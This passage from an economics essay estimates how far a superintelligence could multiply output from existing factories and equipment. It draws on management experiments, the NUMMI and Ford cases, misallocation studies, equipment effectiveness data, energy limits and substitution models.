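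This is a multiplier of about 1.17 on existing equipment, and random assignment makes it the least confounded estimate we have. It is also a minimum for those mills, since a few months of basic advice presumably left room for further improvement.

Bloom and colleagues attribute the firms' missed profits mainly to a lack of information. Some owners had never heard of the practices, and others didn't believe the practices would be profitable. Competition hadn't driven out the badly run mills because well-run firms lacked the managerial time to expand. AI could supply large amounts of both information and managerial time. Within three years the advised firms had also opened more plants, so part of the gain went into faster growth.

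But when four of the researchers returned after nine years, they found that the mills had dropped about half of the new practices, often because a manager had left or the directors were short of time (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). An AI manager wouldn't leave or get bored with checking for defects, so it might keep gains that people lose.

A newer experiment is less encouraging about advice that no one acts on. In *Organizational Incentives and the Returns to Technology Adoption*, Adhvaryu, Gade and colleagues (2026) tested a new workplace technology with and without incentives for human resources managers to communicate well with workers. The technology alone had no effect. With the incentives, productivity rose by 5 per cent and absenteeism fell by 13 per cent, as managers responded more and workers reported more production problems. A superintelligence that talks to gearbox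 workers through a headset would also depend on their willingness to report problems.

Until recently, economists had what looked like good, direct evidence on how long the gains from better management last compared with those from better machines. Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, studied a programme that took Italian managers to American companies in the 1950s and gave other Italian firms advanced machines. She reported that firms that sent managers did better for at least fifteen years, while the gains from new machines levelled off.

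The *American Economic Review* retracted the paper on 1 December 2026. In a comment with the same title, Cantoni (2026) reported that the programme was substantially smaller than the paper claimed and that he could not find the archival records of the participating firms and people. The journal had begun investigating in early 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal’s investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026). It hired a font specialist, who concluded that nine of ten images of supposedly mid-century documents contained at least some modern digital text, according to the Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor’s article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026). Giorcelli contests the retraction. Unless someone finds the records, the Italian programme can't serve as evidence for any multiplier.

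### The car plant at Fremont

General Motors (GM) closed its assembly plant at Fremont, California, in 1982, after years of poor quality and bitter disputes with the workforce. Two years later it reopened the plant with Toyota as a joint venture called NUMMI. Toyota ran the plant by its own methods, which let any worker stop the line to fix a fault and had teams keep improving their own jobs. The Lean Enterprise Institute says that about 85 per cent of the first workers were union members from the old plant, and that quality went from GM's worst to its best in a year.

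*Faster Better Cheaper in the History of Manufacturing* gives the usual account, in which the plant made almost twice as many vehicles with the same labour force and absenteeism fell from 20 per cent to under 3 per cent. If the machines were also the same, m was nearly 2.

A more careful comparison gives a smaller difference. In 1986 John Krafcik, then at MIT, compared NUMMI with the old Fremont plant, a GM plant at Framingham in Massachusetts and Toyota's plant at Takaoka in Japan. He adjusted the hours to cover the same standard tasks on a comparable car. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) gives the results as 31 hours per car at Framingham, 19 at NUMMI and 16 at Takaoka. Framingham also had 130 assembly defects per 100 cars, while NUMMI and Takaoka each had 45.

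NUMMI therefore made about 1.6 times as many cars per hour of labour as a traditional GM plant. To get m, we also have to count machines. If labour accounts for two thirds of output, as in the textbook production function, and each car used as much machinery as before, then output per combined input rose by a factor of 1.6^(2/3), or about 1.4.

How much of even this came from management depends on what else changed. The partners built a new press shop, put welding robots into the body shop, and switched the plant to a small car based on the Toyota Corolla, which Toyota had designed to be easy to assemble. So the Lean Enterprise Institute can't be quite right when it says "The only thing that changed was the system", and neither can *Faster Better Cheaper*, which says the hardware was the same. Labor Notes, a magazine for trade unionists, calls most of the familiar story about the same workforce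 a myth. NUMMI initially hired far fewer people than GM had once employed there, so it had some choice about whom to take back.

Krafcik adjusts for some of the differences between the cars, but not for how the workers were chosen. But robots can't explain much of the lead, because GM was spending heavily on them at other plants in the same years without matching NUMMI. I think most of the 1.4 came from management, though nobody can separate the causes exactly.

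Toyota's methods also had to suit the product and the people. The MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint* discusses a comparison in which NUMMI needed 21 hours per car and Volvo's Uddevalla plant, where small teams built whole cars, needed 40. That gap includes differences in the cars and the equipment, so it is weak evidence of how much more Uddevalla could have produced with the same machines and better management.

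American carmakers eventually closed most of the gap. By 1993, Japanese-run plants in North America averaged 18.2 hours per car, and plants run by the three big American companies averaged 20. A superintelligence that took over a car plant today would find much of what gave Toyota its advantage already in use.

### Moving machines and workers between firms

An economy can also lose output even when every plant is well run. Suppose a machine tool adds $10,000 of output a year at a subsidised firm that has too many machines, but would add $30,000 at a gearbox factory that can't get a loan. Moving it would raise output by $20,000 a year, even if neither firm were run any better. A planner with perfect information would keep moving machines and workers until an extra machine added the same value at every firm, and likewise for an extra worker.

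Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow estimated how much such a planner could gain in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (2009). In their model, firms in an industry sell slightly different products, and each hires and invests until an extra unit of input no longer pays. Without taxes, subsidies or credit limits that favour some firms, revenue per unit of input would then be the same in all of them. Any differences are a sign that inputs are in the wrong place. If the differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the gain from removing them is roughly

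ln(best output / actual output) = (σ/2) V

where V is the variance of the logarithm of revenue per unit of input, and σ measures how readily customers switch between firms' products. Hsieh and Klenow set σ at 3. In the United States in 1997, the standard deviation was about 0.49, so V was 0.24 and the gain was e^0.36, or 1.43.

They estimate that perfect allocation within industries would bring gains of 30 to 43 per cent in the United States, 86 to 115 per cent in China and 100 to 128 per cent in India. If China and India only allocated inputs as well as the United States does, China would gain 30 to 50 per cent and India 40 to 60 per cent. I find these smaller figures more believable, because at least one real economy has reached that standard.

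The results depend heavily on σ. Raising it from 3 to 5 roughly doubles the Chinese gain, from 87 to 184 per cent in 2005, because a productive firm can then expand much further before its extra output loses much of its value to customers. Syverson (2004) argues that weak plants survive because customers often can't switch suppliers so easily. Concrete, for example, sets before a truck can carry it very far, so a planner couldn't supply a whole country from the most efficient plant.

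Measurement error is a bigger problem for the method. If a firm overstates its revenue or fails to report some of its machines, its revenue per unit of input looks too high, and the formula counts the mistake as misallocation. If half of the US variance is error, the gain falls from 43 per cent to about 20 per cent.

Klenow later corrected for measurement error with Mark Bils and Cian Ruane in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?* (2021). Their method uses the fact that a plant's revenue responds less to extra inputs when error has inflated its apparent productivity. The correction cuts the possible gains by 20 per cent in India and 60 per cent in the United States. Applying these cuts to the original estimates leaves gains of 80 to 102 per cent in India and 12 to 17 per cent in the United States, though this is only a rough guide because the data differ.

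Even real differences in productivity don't necessarily mean that inputs are in the wrong place. A factory that has just installed machines for next year's orders looks unproductive today, but a planner who knew about the orders wouldn't move the machines. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the cost and delay of adjusting inputs explain some of the differences. A lathe can be moved between towns in a few days, but moving a blast furnace means building another one, which would be new hardware.

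One cause of misallocation is the markups that firms charge over their costs. A firm with a large markup sells too little, so workers and machines that could have made its product go elsewhere. In *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium* (2020), David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi estimate that removing markups would raise US total factor productivity by about 15 per cent. In 1954, Arnold Harberger had put the loss from monopoly at about 0.1 per cent of output. Baqaee and Farhi's estimate is far larger partly because markups differ a lot between firms in the same industry, and partly because firms buy from one another, so one firm's markup raises costs further down the supply chain.

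A superintelligence could not capture this gain through intelligence alone, because the owners of firms with large markups profit from those markups. Someone would have to make the firms sell more or let others replace them.

### Ford's assembly line

The largest well-documented gain from reorganising work came at Henry Ford's Highland Park factory in 1913 and 1914. Horace Arnold and Fay Faurote described it in *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops* (1915). At first, workers assembled each Model T chassis in one place, which took about 12.5 hours of labour. Ford's engineers then used a rope and windlass to drag the chassis across the floor while six assemblers walked with it and picked up parts on the way. This cut the labour to just under six hours. In October 1913 they placed 140 men along the route, each with his own small task, and the time fell below three hours. By the end of April 1914,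 with a chain-driven line at a comfortable working height, assembly took 93 minutes of labour.

Labour per chassis had fallen eightfold. It had already fallen fourfold before anyone installed the powered chain, when the only new equipment was a rope and a windlass. This is the best historical evidence for a large multiplier on existing hardware, because rearranging the same people and parts made them several times as productive.

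But the line depended on earlier investments, and an ordinary car plant of 1913 couldn't have copied it without them. Parts had to fit without filing, and Ford had spent years buying precise, specialised machine tools to make them. The factory was only three years old, and engineers could rearrange its machines to suit the flow of work.

Chassis assembly was also a small part of making a car. In 1914, Ford's roughly 13,000 workers built about 260,000 cars, or 20 each. At around 2,400 hours a year per worker, that is 120 hours of labour per car. The new chassis line saved 11 hours per car, and similar changes saved about six hours on the engine, two on the axle and a quarter of an hour on the magneto, which produced the spark. Without these savings a car would have taken about 139 hours, so the four changes together raised cars per worker by only about 16 per cent.

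This understates what Ford achieved, because his engineers had also been speeding up the machine shops and foundries for years. The rest of the American industry built about 287,000 cars in 1914 with about 66,000 workers, or 4.3 cars per worker. Each Ford worker built 4.6 times as many, although Ford's car was simpler and the company bought some parts from other companies. Labour per car could fall severalfold over several years, but this took new machines, new buildings and a design made for mass production.

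So many Ford workers found the pace and monotony unbearable that in 1913 the company had to hire several times its whole workforce to keep its jobs filled. In January 1914 it roughly doubled pay to five dollars a day for those who qualified. If better direction makes people work harder, some of the extra output comes from extra labour and belongs in L.

### What comparisons between people can bound

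Comparing existing plants gives no information about methods that nobody has tried. A survey of American car plants in early 1913 would have shown the good plants outperforming the bad ones, perhaps by a factor of two. But every plant built each chassis in one place, so the survey would not have shown that a chassis could be assembled in 93 minutes.

So none of these figures puts a strict upper bound on what a superintelligence could achieve. Even the best plant in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' data has human managers with limited attention, who can't watch every bearing or compare thousands of production schedules in a morning. A narrow gap between plants doesn't establish a bound either. Concrete plants may perform similarly because they are near a physical limit, or because they all use the same mediocre method.

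Most of the figures aren't strict lower bounds either, since a superintelligence couldn't give every factory a good location or a famous brand. Only an experiment shows that a gain was achievable, and the Indian one shows this for a small number of mills. People who expect a multiplier near 2 could accept every result here and still be wrong about how much improvement is possible beyond the best human practice. Anyone citing Ford to support a multiplier of 10 or more would need to show that a modern factory still contains jobs as badly arranged as chassis assembly was in 1913. Setting a firmer upper limit requires data on the machines, starting with how many hours they stand idle.

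### Why the gains don't multiply

These results measure much of the same lost output, so multiplying them together would overstate the total. The product would be nearly 4, taking 1.5 for the best US plants, 1.6 for NUMMI, 1.4 for perfect allocation and 1.15 for markups.

NUMMI was one of the better plants, so its lead over Framingham is already part of the spread between plants. Differences in markups are one reason revenue per unit of input varies, so Hsieh and Klenow's estimate includes some of the loss that Baqaee and Farhi estimate.

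The overlap between the first and third figures is less obvious. When one plant earns more revenue than another from the same inputs, Forethought takes this gap as a sign that the lower-earning plant should copy the higher-earning one. Hsieh and Klenow take the same kind of gap as a sign that inputs should move to the higher-earning plant. Both may be partly right, but the whole gap can't be counted as evidence for each.

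The results also measure different things in different places. NUMMI's 1.6 and Ford's 8 are gains in output per hour of labour, while the Indian 17 per cent is a gain in total productivity. An Indian mill that had never tracked its defects could gain a lot from advice that an American car plant already follows. The table converts each result into a rough m relative to present managers.

| Evidence | Measured result | Implied multiplier |
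|---|---|---|
| Average US plant raised to the 90th percentile | 90th makes 1.92 times the 10th, or 75th makes 1.7 times the 25th | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Average US plant raised to the 99th percentile | Gap above the 90th exceeds 1.7 times | about 2.5 |
| Average Chinese or Indian plant raised to the 90th percentile | 90th makes over 5 times the 10th | about 1.8 |
| Very good management practices in US plants | About a fifth of the spread | 1.07 from average, 1.14 from poor |
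| Consulting in Indian textile mills | 17 per cent in the first year | 1.17 |
| Workplace technology with incentives for managers | 5 per cent | 1.05 |
| Management trips from postwar Italy | Retracted | none |
| Toyota's methods at Fremont | 31 hours per car against 19 | about 1.4, including some new equipment |
| Perfect allocation in US manufacturing | 30 to 43 per cent | 1.3 to 1.4, or 1.1 to 1.2 after correcting for error |
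| Allocation in China and India as good as in the US | 30 to 60 per cent | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Perfect allocation in China | 86 to 115 per cent | 1.9 to 2.2 |
| Perfect allocation in India | 100 to 128 per cent | 2.0 to 2.3, or 1.8 to 2.0 after correcting for error |
| No markups in the US | 15 per cent | 1.15 |
| Ford's reorganised assembly jobs | 2.6 to 8 times less labour per job | about 1.2 in cars per worker |

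Using the corrected figures, raising plants to the 90th percentile and allocating inputs perfectly would together multiply output by at most about 1.8 in the United States and 3.6 in India, even if the two gains didn't overlap. Reaching Forethought's factor of 6 for better workers and better firms would therefore require either raising plants to the level of the very best or finding ways of working that today's best plants haven't found.

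## How close equipment already runs to its limits

A machine tool in the gearbox factory can make more if it runs for longer, works faster or spoils fewer parts. The factory can also get more gearboxes out of each tonne of steel and each unit of energy. Engineers can estimate an upper limit for each of these.

### Idle capacity

In October 2026, US industry ran at 76.8 per cent of capacity, and manufacturing alone at 77.1 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026). The average for all industry since 1972 is 79.4 per cent. At full capacity, industry would make 1.30 times as much as it does now, but it has seldom come close to that. In the booms of 1988–89 and 1994–95, it peaked at about 85 per cent, according to Federal Reserve figures, which is only 1.11 times the present rate.

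The slack differs a lot between industries. The table uses Federal Reserve figures for April 2026, which predate a small upward revision to most manufacturing rates.

| Industry | Share of capacity in use | Gain at full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Primary metals | 67.3% | 1.49 |
| Motor vehicles and parts | 68.7% | 1.46 |
| Electric and gas utilities | 71.1% | 1.41 |
| Chemicals | 72.7% | 1.38 |
| Machinery | 81.3% | 1.23 |
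| Mining | 84.6% | 1.18 |
| Petroleum and coal products | 89.6% | 1.12 |

Some of this slack depends more on demand than on how well operators run the plants. A steel mill may have too few orders, and a power company needs spare generators for the hottest afternoons. A superintelligence could use some of the spare generating capacity by moving demand to other hours. If it were also expanding industry as fast as possible, the mill would soon have enough orders.

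However, "capacity" here means less than the machines could physically produce. *Capacity Utilization* (2026), a page in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, defines it as "sustainable maximum output", which allows for normal downtime and a realistic work schedule. A factory that can realistically staff only one eight-hour shift, five days a week, can therefore be at full capacity while its machines sit idle for about three quarters of the week.

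### Hours in the week

One commenter doubted Forethought's tenfold gain, partly because heavy industry and most mines already run day and night. The commenter estimated that light manufacturing, which makes finished goods, runs about 100 of the week's 168 hours. Running those factories nonstop would multiply their output by about 1.68.

The commenter seems to be right about operating hours in heavy industry. Cement kilns run for months between shutdowns, and a blast furnace can suffer serious damage if it cools. But an industry that runs day and night can still have spare capacity, because a steelmaker with few orders can shut one furnace and keep the others going. Metal producers used 94.5 per cent of their capacity at their peak in 1994–95, about 1.4 times the rate in April 2026. Mines and refineries have much less spare capacity than metal producers.

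The 100-hour figure is less reliable, since the commenter got it from o3, an OpenAI chatbot. In Binder's model, running all equipment 168 hours a week multiplied the growth rate by about 2.25, which implies that equipment across the economy now runs for an average of roughly 75 hours. That average includes construction and services as well as factories, so light manufacturing could still be near 100.

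The best source on factory hours is a quarterly government survey of about 7,500 plants, described in the Census Bureau's *Methodology*. Only 40 to 45 per cent of the plants respond. The industry averages give a small workshop the same weight as a car plant, so they probably understate how long the most important machines run. Plants also estimate how much they could make in a national emergency, which is closer to a physical limit than the ordinary measure of capacity.

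Running machines for longer also requires workers. If the gearbox factory spreads its two hundred staff over the whole week, fewer of them are there at any one time. With the textbook production function used earlier, K^(1/3) L^(2/3), running the machines 1.68 times as long with the same labour multiplies output by only 1.68^(1/3), or about 1.19. Multiplying output by the full 1.68 requires either machines that can run unattended or more workers, who count as an increase in L.

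### Stops, slow running and scrap

Factories have their own measure of how much they get from a machine during the hours they plan to use it. Overall equipment effectiveness, which the Japanese engineer Seiichi Nakajima introduced in the 1980s, is the product of three fractions:

effectiveness = availability × performance × quality

Availability is the share of planned time that the machine runs, performance is its actual speed as a share of its rated speed, and quality is the share of its output that is good.

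Suppose a machine tool is scheduled to run for 100 hours this week and can cut ten gears an hour. Breakdowns and set-up changes stop it for 20 hours, so its availability is 80 per cent. In the other 80 hours it cuts 640 gears instead of 800, so its performance is also 80 per cent. Forty of those gears fail inspection, so its quality is 93.75 per cent. It has made 600 good gears out of a possible 1,000, so its effectiveness is 60 per cent. Even perfect direction could raise its output of good gears by a factor of at most 1/0.6, or 1.67, without longer hours, new equipment or a higher rated speed.

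Real machines are close to this example. *Misconceptions Within the Use of Overall Equipment Effectiveness* (Bengtsson, Andersson and Ekström) collects averages from several studies. The two largest are *Identification of maintenance improvement potential using OEE assessment* (Ylipää, Skoogh and colleagues, 2017), which used data from 98 Swedish companies, and *Analysis of Critical Factors for Automatic Measurement of OEE* (Hedman, Subramaniyan and Almström, 2016), which used automatic records from 884 machines in 23 companies. The table also shows the gain from reaching an OEE of 85 per cent, which manufacturers often call world class. That target comes from Nakajima's ideal conditions of 90 per cent availability, 95 per cent performance and 99 per cent quality.

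| Machines | Average effectiveness | Gain at 85 per cent | Gain at 100 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 Swedish companies, 2006–2012 | 51.5% | 1.65 | 1.94 |
| 23 Swedish machine systems | 55% | 1.55 | 1.82 |
| 884 machines, 2013–2014 | 65% | 1.31 | 1.54 |
| Food and drink companies among these | 74% | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| Automated production of separate items among these | 59% | 1.44 | 1.69 |

Much of the lost time looks avoidable. Hedman and colleagues traced 90 per cent of the stop time with a recorded cause to operators' supporting work rather than to the automatic process. An AI that had the next tool and the next batch of steel ready could shorten many of these stops. However, almost half of the losses in their data had no usable description, so their causes are unknown. Human-level AI could probably also get tools ready on time. If so, these gains are mostly an advantage over present managers,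 not over human-level AI.

The measure can understate or overstate how much more a factory could produce. Nakajima's definition leaves out planned downtime, and many companies also leave out time lost for lack of workers or materials, so the true slack is larger. But the measure describes single machines, and if the gear cutters already wait for the furnace that hardens the gears, fixing the cutters' breakdowns doesn't raise the factory's output.

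Rated speeds are not physical limits either. Bengtsson and colleagues mention studies that recorded performance above 100 per cent, because the factory had set the rated speed too low. A superintelligence could raise some of these ratings, but faster machines usually wear out faster. For cutting tools, a rule that the engineer Frederick Taylor published in 1907 relates cutting speed V to tool life T:

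V T^n = C

C is a constant, and n is about 0.25 for common carbide tools, so doubling the speed cuts the tool's life to a sixteenth. Suppose a tool now lasts an hour and takes two minutes to change. Output is highest when the machine cuts at 1.78 times its present speed. Each tool then lasts only six minutes, and the machine spends a quarter of its time on tool changes. The factory makes 1.38 times as many gears as it does now, but uses between five and six times as many tools per gear.

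Even a generous combination of these gains is well below a factor of ten. Going from 100 hours a week to 168 and from 60 per cent effectiveness to 100 gives 1.68 × 1.67, or 2.8. Multiplying by 1.38 for faster cutting gives 3.9, which is too high because the extra tool changes would lower availability. A light factory like this one therefore could not reach Forethought's factor of 6 for better workers and better firms without deeper changes to its product or methods. A plant that already runs day and night at 65 per cent effectiveness can gain at most a factor of 1.54. The capacity figures don't add another factor, since a plant short of orders usually cuts its hours or shuts some machines, and the calculation already counts those idle hours.

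### Energy and materials

A factory might also make more from the same energy. The US Department of Energy has commissioned studies that compare four levels of energy use in an industry. The first is what plants typically used in 2010, and the second is what they would use with the best technology available anywhere. The third, the "practical minimum", is what they would use if technologies still under development turn out to work. The fourth, the thermodynamic minimum, is the least energy their processes would need under ideal conditions.

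The steel figures come from Jamison, Kramer and colleagues (2015), *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Saving Opportunities*, and the cement figures from the U.S. Department of Energy (2017), *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Savings Opportunities*. Energy is given in trillions of British thermal units; one trillion is about 293 million kilowatt-hours. The thermodynamic minima are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages. The figures in brackets show how many times more product each unit of energy would yield.

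| US industry | Typical in 2010 | Best available technology | Practical minimum | Thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and steel | 999 | 759 (1.3) | 609 (1.6) | about 380 (2.6) |
| Cement | 245 | 183 (1.3) | 177 (1.4) | about 64 (3.8) |

A single ratio would mean little for chemicals. Many chemical reactions release energy, so the theoretical minimum energy use can be below zero. This also happens in the stage of steelmaking where oxygen burns carbon out of molten iron.

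Even the first 1.3 would mostly not count towards the multiplier on existing hardware, because both studies assume that companies invest in better equipment. Steel is a partial exception. In 2010, after the financial crisis, American mills ran well below capacity and less efficiently than usual. Jamison and colleagues note that some of the savings could come simply from running the mills at better rates. A mill can also save fuel by scheduling work so that steel goes from the caster to the rolling mill while still hot.

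Using less energy doesn't increase a furnace's capacity, either. A kiln that needs a quarter less fuel per tonne of cement still makes the same number of tonnes a day, unless fuel was limiting its output. These ratios matter most for an economy that is short of energy, such as one growing as fast as its power stations allow.

The room for improvement also varies between stages of the same process. The steel study's percentages imply that US blast furnaces used only about 1.35 times the thermodynamic minimum energy, because removing oxygen from iron ore takes a lot of energy by any method. Hot rolling, which presses steel into sheets and bars, used about a fifth of the industry's energy, but its theoretical minimum is close to zero. In principle, a plant could cast steel almost in its final shape and avoid most of the reheating and rolling. Some plants already do this for certain products,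 but this requires different casting machines.

A superintelligence could get below the practical minimum, which covers only technologies that people had already begun to develop. The thermodynamic minimum is firm, but only for a particular product made from particular materials. It doesn't determine how much steel a building needs, and buildings seem to use much more than they need. Muiris Moynihan and Julian Allwood, engineers at the University of Cambridge, examined more than 10,000 steel beams in 23 British buildings for a 2014 paper. On average, the beams used less than half of their capacity. Designers often repeat one heavy beam throughout a building because working out the lightest safe beam for each position takes time. An AI would have time to do this for every beam, so it might get nearly twice as many buildings from the same steel without replacing any machines, though builders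 would have to keep track of many more kinds of beam.

Factories also cut away a lot of metal. Allwood, Jonathan Cullen and Rachel Milford estimated in 2011 that about a quarter of the world's liquid steel and 40 per cent of its liquid aluminium never reach a finished product, because manufacturers trim the metal off and melt it down. Without this waste, the same liquid metal would make about 1.3 times as many steel goods and 1.7 times as many aluminium ones. Better software can fit more car doors onto a sheet of steel, but round parts always leave gaps, and eliminating the remaining waste would take new ways of forming metal.

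Physics allows much larger gains if the whole energy system can be redesigned. In 2010 Cullen and Allwood estimated that the world's engines, furnaces, motors and lamps were only 11 per cent efficient overall. If they all worked at their theoretical limits, people could get the same heat, light and motion from about a ninth of the energy. In 2011, with Edward Borgstein, they studied the systems that use this heat, light and motion, such as houses that leak heat and cars that push air aside. They found that practical design changes could avoid 73 per cent of world energy use, making each unit of energy go 3.7 times as far. If the two savings were independent, together they would let people get very roughly thirty times as much from each unit of energy.

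A thirtyfold gain in energy efficiency is about ten times the most generous figure for running a light factory's existing machines longer and without losses, and people could reach it only by replacing most of the world's vehicles, buildings and industrial plant. This fits Kokotajlo's expectation that the largest gains will come from new hardware. However, a machine that uses a thirtieth of the energy doesn't necessarily make parts any faster.

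### Making something more valuable

A plant near its physical limits can still raise the value of its output by making something else, such as robots instead of cars. Suppose a car and a robot each sell for $30,000, and a car weighs as much as twenty robots. A factory that turns the metal for one car into twenty robots then makes $600,000 worth of goods instead of $30,000. That is a multiplier of 20 in value, with no increase in the tonnes shipped.

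These prices would change as more robots were made. If a robot's price fell to $5,000, the twenty would be worth $100,000 and the multiplier would be 3.3. The multiplier would be even lower if cars became scarce and their price rose, because each batch of robots is made in place of a car. Part of the gain would also depend on new hardware, because the presses that stamp car doors can't cut the small, precise gears in a robot's joints.

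The commenter on Forethought's note who suggested this switch also described how people might manage with fewer new cars and appliances. Robots could drive the cars people already own, which would take far less material than building new self-driving ones. One household robot could wash dishes by hand for several homes. Builders could use wood and unreinforced concrete, leaving the steel for robots. The commenter also thought repair and maintenance could speed up more than manufacturing, and good repairs would matter more if factories made fewer replacements.

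Switching a plant to a more valuable product counts towards the multiplier on existing hardware if the switch needs little new equipment. Chip factories come closest to this, since the same machines can make a phone processor or an AI processor that sells for many times as much per wafer. But owners already try to make whatever sells best, so a large gain requires a product whose value has suddenly risen. A humanoid robot becomes much more valuable once an AI can run it well. Human-level AI might be enough for that, in which case much of the gain from switching to robots would disappear when measured against an economy that already has human-level AI.

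## Whether slow steps cap the gain

Longer hours and fewer stops could nearly triple the gearbox factory's output. To go further, a superintelligence would have to get more gearboxes out of each hour of machine time, and some steps, such as heating steel and drying paint, may not go any faster however well someone directs them. People who expect a multiplier near 2 think such steps soon limit the total gain, while those who expect 100 or more think a superintelligence would find ways around them.

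### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the basic argument in 1967, about computers with many processors. Suppose a gearbox takes one unit of time to make. A share s of that time goes on steps that don't improve, and a superintelligence makes the rest go k times as fast. The new time is s + (1 − s)/k, so output rises by a factor of

m = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

However large k becomes, s stays in the denominator, so m can't exceed 1/s.

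| Multiplier | Largest share of the work that can stay unimproved | Speed-up needed elsewhere if half that share stays unimproved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 3 times |
| 10 | 10% | 19 times |
| 100 | 1% | 199 times |

A multiplier of 2 is possible even if half the work stays as slow as before, although the other half must then take almost no time. A multiplier of 100 requires at least 99 per cent of the work to speed up. Even if all of it speeds up, it must go 100 times as fast. If half a per cent stays as slow as before, the rest must go 199 times as fast.

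The law assumes that time saved on one step can be spent on another, as when one machinist does the whole job. The limit can be lower on a line of separate machines. If every gear has to pass through a hardening furnace that is already in use 80% of the time, m can't exceed 1.25, however fast the other steps become.

However, a step can be slow without limiting output. Paint that needs twelve hours to dry delays every gearbox by twelve hours, but a drying room that holds 500 gearboxes can release 1,000 a day, and the factory makes only 1,000 a week. The effect on m depends on how much scarce equipment each gearbox ties up, and for how long. Many of the slow steps people mention, such as concrete hardening, lengthen building delays more than they lower m.

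### How far thinking can replace hardware

Thinking can sometimes make up for a shortage of machines. For example, a planner who finds a shorter cutting path gets more gears from the same machine tool. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. When σ is 0, producers need the inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for almost any shortage of the other.

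The usual formula, with hardware X and cognitive work S both set to 1 today, is

Y = (α X^θ + (1 − α) S^θ)^(1/θ), where θ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here α is the share of income that now goes to hardware. If σ is below 1, θ is negative, so S^θ shrinks towards zero as S grows. With X fixed at 1, output therefore cannot exceed α^(1/θ). At σ = 0.5, θ is −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with α as the unimproved share.

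*Hardware and software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) applies this formula to the whole US economy. It defines hardware as whatever performs physical action, including human muscle and machines, and software as whatever supplies instructions, including human thought and AI. This division suits the multiplier, which also holds machines and hands fixed and changes only how someone directs them. The paper sets α at 0.44 and σ at 0.83 to roughly match American growth, wages and labour's share of income from 1968 to 2019.

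The table keeps their α and shows what happens to output if cognitive input rises while hardware stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Ten times the cognitive input | A thousand times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (hard to substitute) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.83 | 3.2 | 15 | 61 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 48 | no limit |
| 2 (easy to substitute) | 4.9 | 329 | no limit |

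A thousandfold increase in thinking multiplies output by 1.4 if substitution is hard and by more than 300 if it is easy. A tenfold increase multiplies output by 1.4 to 4.9. People with different estimates of σ can therefore roughly agree about the gains from modest improvements in management but disagree widely about the gains from superintelligence.

Past data can't show which row is right. Between 1968 and 2019, software in this model grew about sixfold and hardware about two and a half times, so nobody has observed an economy in which thinking became a thousand times as plentiful relative to machines. Growiec and colleagues also chose σ to fit a few broad averages, and note that the usual estimate for capital and labour is lower, about 0.6.

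Even 0.6 may be too high for existing hardware. Such estimates come from economies in which firms can buy different machines when prices change, but a factory that has to keep its fifty machine tools has fewer options. The model also doesn't track the age of machines, and it treats installed equipment as if firms could reshape it freely. I therefore put more weight on the rows from 0.3 to 0.6, where the ceiling is between 1.4 and 3.4. That range includes the factor of nearly three from longer hours and fewer stops, which came from a different kind of evidence.

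Before the industrial revolution, people had land, muscle and hardly any machines. The model implies that even unlimited knowledge would have left output per worker below a fixed ceiling, unless people had used that knowledge to build engines.

In the newest version, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) leaves out muscle and divides the inputs into physical capital, human cognitive work and AI. Once AI can do every essential task, physical capital replaces human thought as the bottleneck, and capital owners' share of income rises towards 100 per cent. Before then, AI's own share may surge for a while. Growiec and colleagues expect the size of this surge to depend on how much of the existing equipment, designed for human operators, AI can also run, but they don't quantify it.

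Growth can be very fast once hardware can multiply, even if the gain from a fixed amount of hardware is small. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect growth to rise towards 20 to 30 per cent a year, about ten times the present rate, as computers and robots accumulate. They assume that energy and other equipment won't hold this back, because enough investment can get round some of the physical limits.

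AI research is one of the few fields where anyone has tried to measure how well thinking can replace hardware. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024, and its baseline estimate is that researchers' labour and computing power are strong substitutes. But if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest current models, computing power may remain a bottleneck however many AI researchers there are. Whether it does depends on how well small experiments can stand in for large ones, which is hard to know in advance in any field.

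### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones calls steps that hold back the rest "weak links". His *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer inverts it almost instantly. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) asks whether anyone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become would have predicted another half-century of 2 per cent growth.

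Jones and Tonetti set σ between tasks at 0.3 in their model. In support, they cite computers' share of US business income, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though computers are everywhere. If extra computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have kept rising. They also calculate that if American businesses had used ever better machines since 1950, but only on the tasks machines already did that year, 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity since then would have been lost. Improving the same tasks repeatedly evidently yields less and less, and most of the gain comes from extending the improvement to new tasks.

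The history of computers probably understates what a superintelligence could do, partly because computers are a small part of the economy. If software makes up 2 per cent of output, then by Amdahl's law an unlimited supply of it would make us only about 2 per cent richer. All cognitive work together earns 56 per cent of income in Growiec's 2024 model, so improving all of it could raise output by much more.

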